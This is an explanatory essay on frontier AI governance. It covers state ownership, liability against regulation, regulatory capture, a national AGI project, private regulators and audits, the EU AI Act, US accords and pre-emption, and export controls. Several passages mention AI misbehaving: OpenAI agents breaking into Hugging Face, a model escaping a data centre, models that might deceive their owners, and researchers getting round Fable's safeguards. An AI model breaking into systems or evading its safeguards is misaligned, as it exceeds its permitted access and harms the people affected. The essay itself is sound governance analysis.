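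Supporters reply that a stake gives the public some oversight of the company and a share of the gains. How much oversight depends on the terms. When Intel announced its deal, it said the government would get no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. Even half of a company's shares might not bring control if the founders held most of the votes, as at Anthropic. Governments can also demand safety records and inspections by law, without buying a stake.

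The case for sharing the gains is stronger. If the public bears the risk of an AI disaster, it seems fair for the public to receive some of the profits. Dividends could support people who lose their jobs to AI. But dividends don't make a disaster less likely, and they would go to Americans, while the harm might fall anywhere.

Public ownership doesn't have to lead to lax regulation. Norway owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and a separate authority enforces offshore safety. A similar separation could help with AI if the regulator had its own budget and the officials managing the shares couldn't dismiss its head. The separation would be harder to maintain if the Pentagon wanted the model urgently and the Treasury wanted the dividends, because the regulator would have to resist two powerful departments.

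### Does the state always take control?

Buying shares is only one way for a government to gain influence over AI, and some people expect governments to end up with much more influence than shares would give them. A 2026 paper on the "end of the foundation model era" (foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models) claims that every technology that alters the power of states ends up under state authority.

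Nuclear weapons fit the claim, and so do parts of Anthropic's experience. The Pentagon could exclude the company from defence work, and in June an export order led it to switch off two of its models for all customers until the government relented. But the Pentagon did not get Claude without the two limits. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic but never did.

In other cases, governments have loosened their control over a powerful technology. England stopped licensing the press in 1695, even though printing had helped to spread rebellion. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but it had relaxed most of the rules by 2000. Ordinary phones now use encryption that police struggle to break. The internet grew out of a Pentagon project, and private companies now run most of it.

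The printing press and encryption are counterexamples to the claim if it means that the state decides who may use a technology and for what. The claim is easier to defend if any regulation counts as state authority, since governments do regulate publishers and phone companies. But bakeries would then be under state authority too, and the claim would imply very little about AI.

States seem to keep control of a technology most easily when it needs rare materials or large sites that officials can find. Nuclear bombs need uranium or plutonium, while anyone can copy encryption software. Frontier AI resembles both. A government can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city and decide who may train a model there. It has much less power over an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers, because it would have to find every copy.

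## Control by rules, licences and state ownership

A government that can find a data centre still has to decide how to control the model inside it. It can let victims sue after an accident, set rules in advance, license private firms to check models, or take over AI development itself.

### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell sets out four factors for choosing between liability and advance regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it could escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, some of these factors favour liability and others favour regulation.

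Companies usually understand the dangers of their technology better than regulators do, which favours liability because it lets companies decide how much care to take. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers it likely that developers know much more than regulators, partly because some of what they know is hard to convey. An engineer who has spent a year training a model may sense where it will fail but be unable to explain this in a report. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model's new abilities can surprise even its developers. Governments also know some things that companies don't, such as which terrorist groups are looking for a pathogen. In Shavell's model, a company that underestimates such a danger takes even less care under liability than it otherwise would.

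Developers' limited ability to pay for harm is a reason to favour regulation. No developer could pay for the worst accidents, and Trout cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies take less care when they can't pay in full. A ban works regardless of a company's assets, while compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers will cover.

Developers are easier to sue for some harms than for others. A man who fell ill after following a chatbot's advice can show the court the conversation, but malware is much harder to trace to a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation, under which a developer needs the government's permission before it goes ahead. One of its reasons is that AI's possible harms are too hard to predict for liability to make developers bear enough of the risk.

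Liability normally costs less than regulation, even though Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Courts cost money only after somebody has been hurt, whereas inspectors draw salaries every year. Frontier AI is an exception because so few companies build it. An agency with 200 inspectors could send 40 to each of five developers, but it couldn't do much about the thousands of businesses that use their models.

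| Test | A chatbot gives one customer dangerous advice | A frontier model helps to cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer, which favours liability | Mostly the developer, though the government may know more about attackers |
| Could the developer pay? | Yes, which favours liability | No, which favours regulation |
| Could it escape a lawsuit? | Less easily, which favours liability | Often, which favours regulation |
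| What would each system cost? | Courts are cheaper than inspecting every use | Inspecting a few developers is cheap compared with the harm |

The four tests mostly agree for ordinary harms, but for catastrophes the first test conflicts with the other three, because the government has to write the rules for a danger that the company understands better.

### Using both at once

Shavell usually favours combining the two methods, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a company that spends *x* million dollars on care has a 1/(1 + *x*) chance of an accident. Spending $9 million cuts the chance to 10%, and spending $19 million cuts it to 5%. An accident at company A would do $100 million of harm, and one at company B would do $700 million. Each company knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the average, $400 million.

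If the regulator relies on rules alone, it chooses the standard *s* that minimises

*s* + *p*(*s*)*E*(*h*)

where *p*(*s*) is the chance of an accident and *E*(*h*) is the average harm. The answer is $19 million for both companies, which is too much for A and too little for B. Under strict liability, each company chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that victims will sue and *y* is the most the company can pay. If both companies can pay in full but victims sue only half the time, A spends about $6 million and B about $18 million. Both spend too little, though B at least spends more than A.

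With both methods available, the regulator does best to require only $9 million. That is the right amount for A, and the threat of a lawsuit keeps B at $18 million.

| | A spends | B spends | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation alone | $19m | $19m | $78m |
| Liability alone | $6m | $18m | $75m |
| Both | $9m | $18m | $74m |
| Best possible | $9m | $25m | $71m |

The lower standard works only because lawsuits still have some effect. If victims sued after just one accident in ten, B would spend about $7 million to protect itself from lawsuits, and the regulator would have to require $19 million from everybody again. A company also has less incentive to prevent accidents if it can't pay the damages. Rules against everyday AI errors can therefore be fairly lenient, but rules against catastrophes have to be about as strict as if nobody could sue.

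### How regulators fail

The regulator in this example knows the average harm and wants to minimise the total cost, but a real regulator may do neither. If the regulator in the example had thought the average harm was $25 million, it would have required only $4 million of care.

Companies can also influence the people who regulate them, which economists call regulatory capture. Officials need information that only the companies have, and some hope to work for them later. A developer that stands to lose $500 million a year from a rule will send lawyers to the hearings, but few of the 300 million people who would each gain $2 from it will attend. Large companies may even want strict rules, because Google can easily afford compliance costs of $50 million a year, while a start-up may have to close.

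Politicians may also use powers granted for safety for other purposes. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic, though the D.C. Circuit disagreed with her about the motive. A licensing agency for AI models would give a president more opportunities to do this. The agency could use a safety review as a pretext to delay the licence of a company whose chief executive had annoyed the president.

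The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and police it, and the two duties conflicted. Congress created the commission in 1946 to take over the American bomb programme, including Hanford. In 1954 Congress also told it to help private companies build reactors and to protect the public from the reactors' dangers. If the commission demanded an expensive test, it slowed the industry it was supposed to encourage.

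In 1957 a study for the commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Researchers repeated the work for larger reactors in the mid-1960s and estimated as many as 45,000 deaths. The commission did not release the later results until 1973, when critics threatened to sue. Meanwhile, engineers testing a small model reactor in Idaho had found that emergency cooling water might not reach the core. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts questioned its cooling rules. The head of its reactor division had been moving money from the safety of existing reactors to a new design.

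Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave the licensing of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and put research and weapons under a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Many of the same people moved to the new regulator, and after Three Mile Island a presidential inquiry found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced it.

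Critics now more often say the regulator is too cautious. It would take the blame for an accident but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so delay is the safer choice for its staff. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Separating the two jobs therefore removed one bias but may have introduced another, though too much caution is the less dangerous mistake if an accident could be catastrophic.

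The weapons plants stayed largely outside the new regulator's control. The Department of Energy continued to write and enforce most of the nuclear safety rules for its own sites. Congress had decided that this arrangement was unacceptable for commercial reactors.

### One national project

Some people would go further than regulation and put all frontier AI development under state control. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse has studied how the American government might run such a project, without taking a position on whether it should.

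The first argument for a single project is that it would end the race between companies. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can be applied to four American companies and one Chinese company that all know one another's capabilities. If each minds losing half as much as a disaster (*e* = 0.5) and *µ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 67%. If the American companies merge, leaving two teams, the chance falls to 42%. But governments may mind losing to each other more than companies do. If each minds losing as much as a disaster (*e* = 1), the chance returns to 67%, so the merger has not reduced the risk. The American project might still be safer if pooling talent gave it a longer lead, since the leader in the model takes more care when its rival is far behind. But a merger could also persuade China to start a larger project of its own.

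Security is the better argument for merging laboratories into a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model. If five developers each had a 20% chance of such a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 67%. A single well-guarded project might reduce it to 10%. However, a government can also guard private laboratories without merging them, as it does with weapons contractors. A single project can also be infiltrated, as the original Manhattan Project was when Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

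Relying on a single project also means that if its leaders wrongly believe a method of controlling the model works, no competitor will be trying a different one. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate teams for separate lines of safety research, which would help if the leaders listened to all of them. She also wants the project to be able to give up on AGI if it can't make AGI safe. Few government programmes have done anything similar, and Sentinel continued even with a budget 81% over its estimate, which suggests how hard giving up would be.

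Her other recommendations try to recreate inside the project the checks that it would lose outside. They include:

- a board of technical experts, to which Congress would give the power to forbid the training of a new model;
- a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe and is separate from those who manage it;
- reports on dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a listed ability appears;
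- a channel through which staff can object anonymously, with somebody appointed to argue their case;
- a way for either engineers or leaders to stop work in an emergency.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

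This is a much better design than the Atomic Energy Commission's, but everyone in it would still work for the same government. A president who wanted the model quickly could try to replace the board, and the courts might not hear about it for months. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face was free to announce it and METR was able to investigate. If the project were classified, such an announcement could be a crime.

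The project would also give whoever controlled it enormous power. A president with the only AGI might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, civil servants or taxpayers, all of whom can now refuse it. Hastings-Woodhouse lists planning for the risk of an "internal power grab" among the project's tasks. She also warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving development with the companies.

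### The decentralist argument

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, treats centralised "solutions" to the risks from AGI and advanced nanotechnology (machines that could build things atom by atom) as dangers in themselves. A small laboratory might use either technology to make weapons. To find such a laboratory, a government would have to watch almost everybody, and the paper predicts that it would abuse that power.

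They describe three ways of watching for weapons. The authorities can watch everyone, the authorities and the public can watch each other, or a network of automatic monitors can keep what they record secret unless they detect something that people have agreed on beforehand. They prefer the third. William Binney, an official at the National Security Agency, built an early version called ThinThread, which encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause to look. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections. This supports their distrust of central power, but it also suggests that governments may not keep the protections that the third approach depends on.

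Their argument about AGI starts from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines that trade and cooperate. It has no single goal. Because people mostly join in voluntarily, it tends to move towards outcomes that leave some people better off and nobody worse off. They don't think anyone could design a better goal for an AGI to impose on the world, or that the world would accept one. They therefore argue that society should strengthen voluntary cooperation instead of replacing it with one machine or the government that owns it.

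Externalities are the obvious difficulty with relying on markets. A sale that endangers a stranger is voluntary in any useful sense only if the stranger can defend himself or claim damages.

Peterson and colleagues rely heavily on defence, especially secure computers. But they report that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, and that hardly anybody uses them because replacing existing software would cost too much. They cite an estimate that a cyberattack on the American electric grid could do up to $1 trillion of damage. Software companies and their customers have been free to choose secure systems for decades, but they have left this very dangerous weakness in place, and it's hard to see who would fix it without public money or compulsion.

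Their plan for nanotechnology itself needs a good deal of central power. They propose an "active shield", a network of machines that watch for attacks, watch one another and take immediate physical action against any that break the rules. They accept that the shield would have an effective monopoly on force. To make it trustworthy, they would publish the design and have many countries switch it on at the same moment. But whoever wrote the rules would have decided what everyone else could do once the shield was running.

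The decentralists' warnings are more persuasive than their proposals. Even people who think their shield is fanciful can accept that a government's power to stop a dangerous laboratory should be subject to published rules and review by judges, and that several independent bodies should be able to inspect the laboratory.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a compromise they call regulatory markets. The government sets a target, such as the maximum acceptable chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen. It then licenses private regulators to design the tests and requires every AI company to hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete, so one that invents a better or cheaper test should win more business. This addresses the knowledge problem, because private regulators can pay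 enough to hire engineers away from AI companies.

Competition between regulators can also make them worse, because a company that has to choose a regulator may prefer one that finds nothing wrong. The government therefore has to give regulators a reason to look for problems.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare ways of paying regulators. In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely or cut corners to get ahead. A regulator that doesn't invest catches none of the companies that cut corners. The interesting case is when companies behave safely if the tests are good and unsafely if they aren't.

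Bova and colleagues found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch destabilises the market. Once the tests are good, companies behave safely, so regulators catch nobody and earn no bounties to fund the tests. Regulators that foresee this won't invest in good tests, and companies will cut corners on safety. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found.

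Suppose that good tests cost a regulator $1 million for each company and that the government pays $3 million:

| Payment rule | Regulator's profit if it invests and companies behave | Regulator's profit if it doesn't invest and companies cut corners | Does it invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $2m | $3m | No |
| Bounty for each catch | −$1m | $0 | No |
| Fee unless it misses something | $2m | $0 | Yes |

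The last row assumes that the government discovers every failure. If it discovers only a fraction *d* of them, a lazy regulator can expect $3 million × (1 − *d*), and investing pays better only if *d* is more than a third. The government could make up for poor detection by paying more, but Bova and colleagues found that overly generous payments encourage regulators to hold back AI systems that are fairly safe. Their scheme therefore still needs a competent public agency to check the regulators. That agency could learn of some failures from leaks and small accidents, but it might discover the most serious ones only after a catastrophe.

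The model has 50 companies and 50 regulators. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, and a private regulator that lost one of five clients would lose a fifth of its revenue. The model's companies also respond to good tests by behaving well, which real companies might not do if being first were worth enough to them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a private governance scheme that developers could choose to join. In return, they could not be sued in tort (the ordinary law of accidents) when a user misused their models. They would still be liable for harm from their own use of the models, and under consumer protection, civil rights and other statutes. Under a weaker version, courts would presume that a developer wasn't liable unless the victim proved otherwise.

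The reward helps most those developers that fear lawsuits, and developers have least reason to fear lawsuits over catastrophes that would bankrupt them or leave nobody to sue. The framework could therefore remove much ordinary liability in return for private rules that might not be strict. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed a similar exchange. The Attorney General would approve private certifiers, and certified developers would have a defence in some injury cases.

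### Who pays the auditor

A simpler mixed method is the compulsory audit, in which the law makes a developer let outsiders check its safety work. The auditor has to find out whether the company has done what it promised or what the law requires, but doesn't have to invent rules.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal here too. Factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues persuaded the state to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a common fund and have others repeat a sample of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less.

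Auditing AI is harder, because no instrument measures whether a model would deceive its owner. But the payment could work the same way. Each developer could pay into a fund, and a public body could choose the auditor and occasionally send a second one to repeat the tests. This would answer part of Weil's objection to letting developers hire their own auditors, though an auditor paid from a fund still wouldn't lose money when a model it had approved caused harm.

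California's AB 1405, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in the state Assembly in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. The register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but each company would still choose and pay its own auditor from those enrolled.

### European powers and American promises

The European Union has gone furthest towards direct regulation. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model initially falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it and impose fines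 of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the EU AI Act, a company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The European fine is large enough to influence a company's decisions if the Commission has enough experts to recognise a poor risk assessment. Developers still write these assessments themselves, so they continue to know more than the Commission.

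The American federal government relies mainly on companies' promises. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The White House discussed the rules with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August but kept them private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. But companies left out of those discussions may not know what the government wants to test. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing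 a law.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other computer systems;
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
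- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't set up a common auditor chosen by the government or require a particular testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The vice president said on the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

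Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. Some auditors may therefore start work before there are minimum standards to audit against.

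The accord has some force. A listed company such as Anthropic could face shareholder lawsuits if it lied about keeping its promises, and an auditor's report could give insurers some of the information they lack. But a company that openly withdrew would face no penalty from the government.

In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring says it will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. It has the same two aims as the Atomic Energy Commission, but the announcement does not give it the commission's power to issue licences.

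These schemes run from the one that depends most on companies and markets to the one that depends most on the state:

| Scheme | What companies and markets do | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies choose their standards and auditors; investors may punish broken promises | Holds meetings and agrees on dates |
| AB 1405, as introduced | Companies choose and pay auditors | Keeps a register of auditors |
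| SB 813, as introduced | Developers choose whether to seek a private certificate | Approves certifiers and limits some lawsuits |
| California's SB 53 | Customers, investors and insurers can use what developers disclose | Requires disclosure, with small penalties |
| Regulatory market | Private regulators compete to design tests | Sets targets, licenses regulators and makes companies hire one |
| EU AI Act | Developers assess their own risks | Can test models, withdraw them and impose large fines |
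| Single national project | Contractors supply parts and staff | Funds, builds and polices the technology |

### Congress and the states

In early December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The main dispute is about pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Many state legislators fear that Congress will replace their rules with weaker ones.

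Trump has tried to restrain the states without a new statute. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes what followed in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department challenged the state's 2024 AI Act in court, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. A developer and the federal government both opposed a state regulator, which is consistent with capture, though Colorado's politicians may have had their own doubts about the original act.

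Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished ten days later.

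A federal minimum of this kind has some of the advantages of Shavell's combination. Congress can set requirements for every frontier developer, and a state that knows of a further danger can add its own. States can also try different rules and find out which work. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants the state's AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He would leave catastrophes that cross state lines to the federal government. That division is sensible because a model that escaped from a data centre in Utah could do damage in Ohio, whose residents can't vote for Utah's legislators.

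The industry objects to the cost of conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that they burden small businesses most. His group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster use of AI, and the estimate doesn't measure what an accident would cost.

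Elections may matter more than either argument. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half the voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Members of both parties support compulsory safety rules for frontier developers, but Trump can veto any bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain for that reason.

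## How confining a technology to a few developers widens gaps between countries

American rules on frontier AI affect which models a Kenyan bank or a Chilean hospital can use, even though Kenyans and Chileans can't vote for Congress. An access restriction, meaning a rule or company policy that limits who may build, buy or use a technology, may make the whole world safer. But it can also make countries that have no developers of their own poorer or weaker than they would be without it.

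### From fewer sellers to less influence

Licences, security rules and export limits can reduce the number of companies that sell a technology. Suppose that businesses in one country would gain $1 billion a year from a foreign AI model that costs $200 million a year to run for them. If several developers competed, the price would fall towards $200 million and the businesses would keep most of the remaining $800 million. A developer with no competitors could charge $700 million. The businesses would still buy, since they would gain $300 million, but an extra $500 million a year would go abroad as profit.

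According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a study of AI in low- and middle-income countries, advanced language models have so far become much cheaper to use, and companies give several good ones away. The prediction that prices will rise assumes tighter restrictions. Even then, it could be wrong if customers of the restricted American companies moved to Chinese ones.

Dependence on a few suppliers already exists, but a factory keeps the machines it has bought even if their maker's government turns hostile. By contrast, whoever runs an AI model can cut off a hospital that uses it over the internet. The hospital also becomes more vulnerable as the model becomes more useful, because its staff hand over more of their work to it.

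Being cut off from the strongest AI models can also weaken a country's defences. These models can find flaws in software, which helps both engineers repair it and criminals break into it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares a country whose adversaries have such models, but whose own engineers don't, to an underfunded organisation running outdated software.

Countries without a frontier developer also have little influence over the rules. The American and Chinese governments negotiate because each wants concessions from the other, but neither needs much from a country that only buys the technology. At a workshop described in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), participants worried that high costs and export restrictions were locking smaller and poorer countries out of the industry. Such countries would import technology they could not inspect or shape.

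High prices mainly widen gaps in wealth, whereas the threat of a cut-off, weak defences and lack of influence widen gaps in power. One gap can narrow while the other widens. If Chilean companies used American models to catch up with American incomes, the wealth gap would narrow, but Washington would have more power over Chile. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses Chile and Spain as examples of countries that actively promote AI but depend on foreign chips, cloud systems and frontier models.

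### A four-month delay and ten years of exclusion

The wealth a country loses depends mostly on how long it goes without access. Suppose that two countries both start with an income of $1,000 a person, and that access to AI raises yearly growth from 1.5% to 3%. One country gets access immediately and the other after *t* years. The first country's lead in income is then:

(1.03 / 1.015)ᵗ − 1

The lead stops growing when the second country gets access, because both then grow at 3%.

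| Time without access | Lasting lead of the country with immediate access |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 1.5% |
| 10 years | 16% |
| 20 years | 34% |

After ten years, the country with immediate access has an income of $1,344 per person. A country that waited four months has $1,337, and one that never got access has $1,161. Even if every later model also arrived four months late, the gap between the first two countries would stay at 0.5%, provided the older models still raised growth to 3%.

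The growth rates in this example are invented, and the World Bank says definitive evidence that AI is speeding up economic growth is still hard to find. If AI raised growth much more than the example assumes, the same delay would leave a larger gap. With growth of 30% a year, a four-month delay would leave a gap of nearly 9%.

A four-month delay in getting a model might hardly affect a country's income, but it could matter much more for the country's power relative to its rivals. If a hostile government gets a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software in March, and the grid's engineers get it in July, the attacker has four months to cause a blackout. During those months, the country's government would be open to blackmail.

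### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for selected users because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had extra safeguards that were supposed to make it safe for the public.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody that night but kept its older models available. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular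 AI models rather than at chips.

The government did not publish the letter, and people disagree about what prompted it. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that most of its models could find the flaw the researchers had found. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* cites a single source for another explanation, that officials feared a group linked to China had got into Mythos and might copy it.

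Neither explanation fits the order very well. If the safeguards were faulty, an American criminal could get around them as easily as a foreign one. Fear of Chinese copying is a better reason to exclude foreigners, but it hardly required a ban that covered British hospitals.

The department loosened the order on 26 June. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos without a licence, but that otherwise only approved American institutions could have it. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In exchange, Anthropic had blocked most uses of the workaround, though the block sometimes flagged harmless requests. It also promised the American government earlier access to models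 that could affect national security. Customers abroad got back a more restricted model, on terms their own governments had not negotiated.

### How other countries reacted

France's president warned that governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had turned off the model while British researchers, companies and hospitals were trying it out, according to mitk.am's *«Զարթոնքի կոչ»* (2026), an Armenian account of the reactions. The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners.

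The immediate damage was probably small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) points out that hardly any European company could have built its business around models that were only days old. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop midway through a task. But even if all the extra growth in the two-country example came from these two models, 18 days without them would leave a gap of less than 0.1%.

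The Europeans were reacting to what Washington might do next. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to American control of GPS. The United States kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems, which no poor country could have afforded.

Researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond to the AI order. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok, of LMU Munich, calls for joint investment like the effort that created Airbus. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks Europe can't build models to compete with Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts, backed by trade threats. Costs support Röttger's view, because Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year.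 At that rate, the successor to a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $8–43 billion in three years.

### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic restricted access to its strongest models before the government did. In April 2026 it decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company let only the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies test the model, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

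The companies in such a programme come mostly from rich countries, because few poor ones have a large technology company or a well-known security vendor. The June order then made nationality an explicit criterion. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still trying to widen access to Mythos 5 and hoped to include users abroad. ITPro later reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. Bangladesh has little reason to expect access if a close ally with expert testers can't count on it.

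Other developers have reportedly let the American government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* calls this a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide whether each model is available to the public, only to approved users, or to nobody.

A limited release can still protect people in countries that don't take part. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model, Mythos, had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If Microsoft repairs one of these flaws in Windows, a clinic in Malawi can get the repair without using Mythos. But the clinic has to install the update, and companies with access to Mythos have little reason to examine software that only Malawi's tax office uses.

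### Controls on chips

A country that can't rely on American models might train its own or run an open-weight one, but it would need chips for either. In October 2022 the United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It later extended them to other countries that might pass the chips on. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that covered the whole world:

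| Countries | Treatment under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Eighteen close allies | Preferential access |
| Most others | Caps on the computing power they could import |
| Countries under American arms embargoes | Almost no access |

All eighteen close allies were rich. Nearly every poor country faced a cap or an embargo. Some American allies did too, and they complained. Few of the poorest countries could have afforded enough chips to reach a cap. A cap would have mattered more to a country like India, which has the engineers for a large AI industry.

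The rule also restricted the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, which developers do not publish. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. If open models caught up with the best closed ones within months, this part of the rule would only have delayed other countries' access.

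The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. The Commerce Department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Older restrictions remain. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* explains that advanced chips still need a licence if the buyer's parent company is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in another country. A Chinese company that wanted to build a data centre in Kenya with American chips would therefore need permission from the US government.

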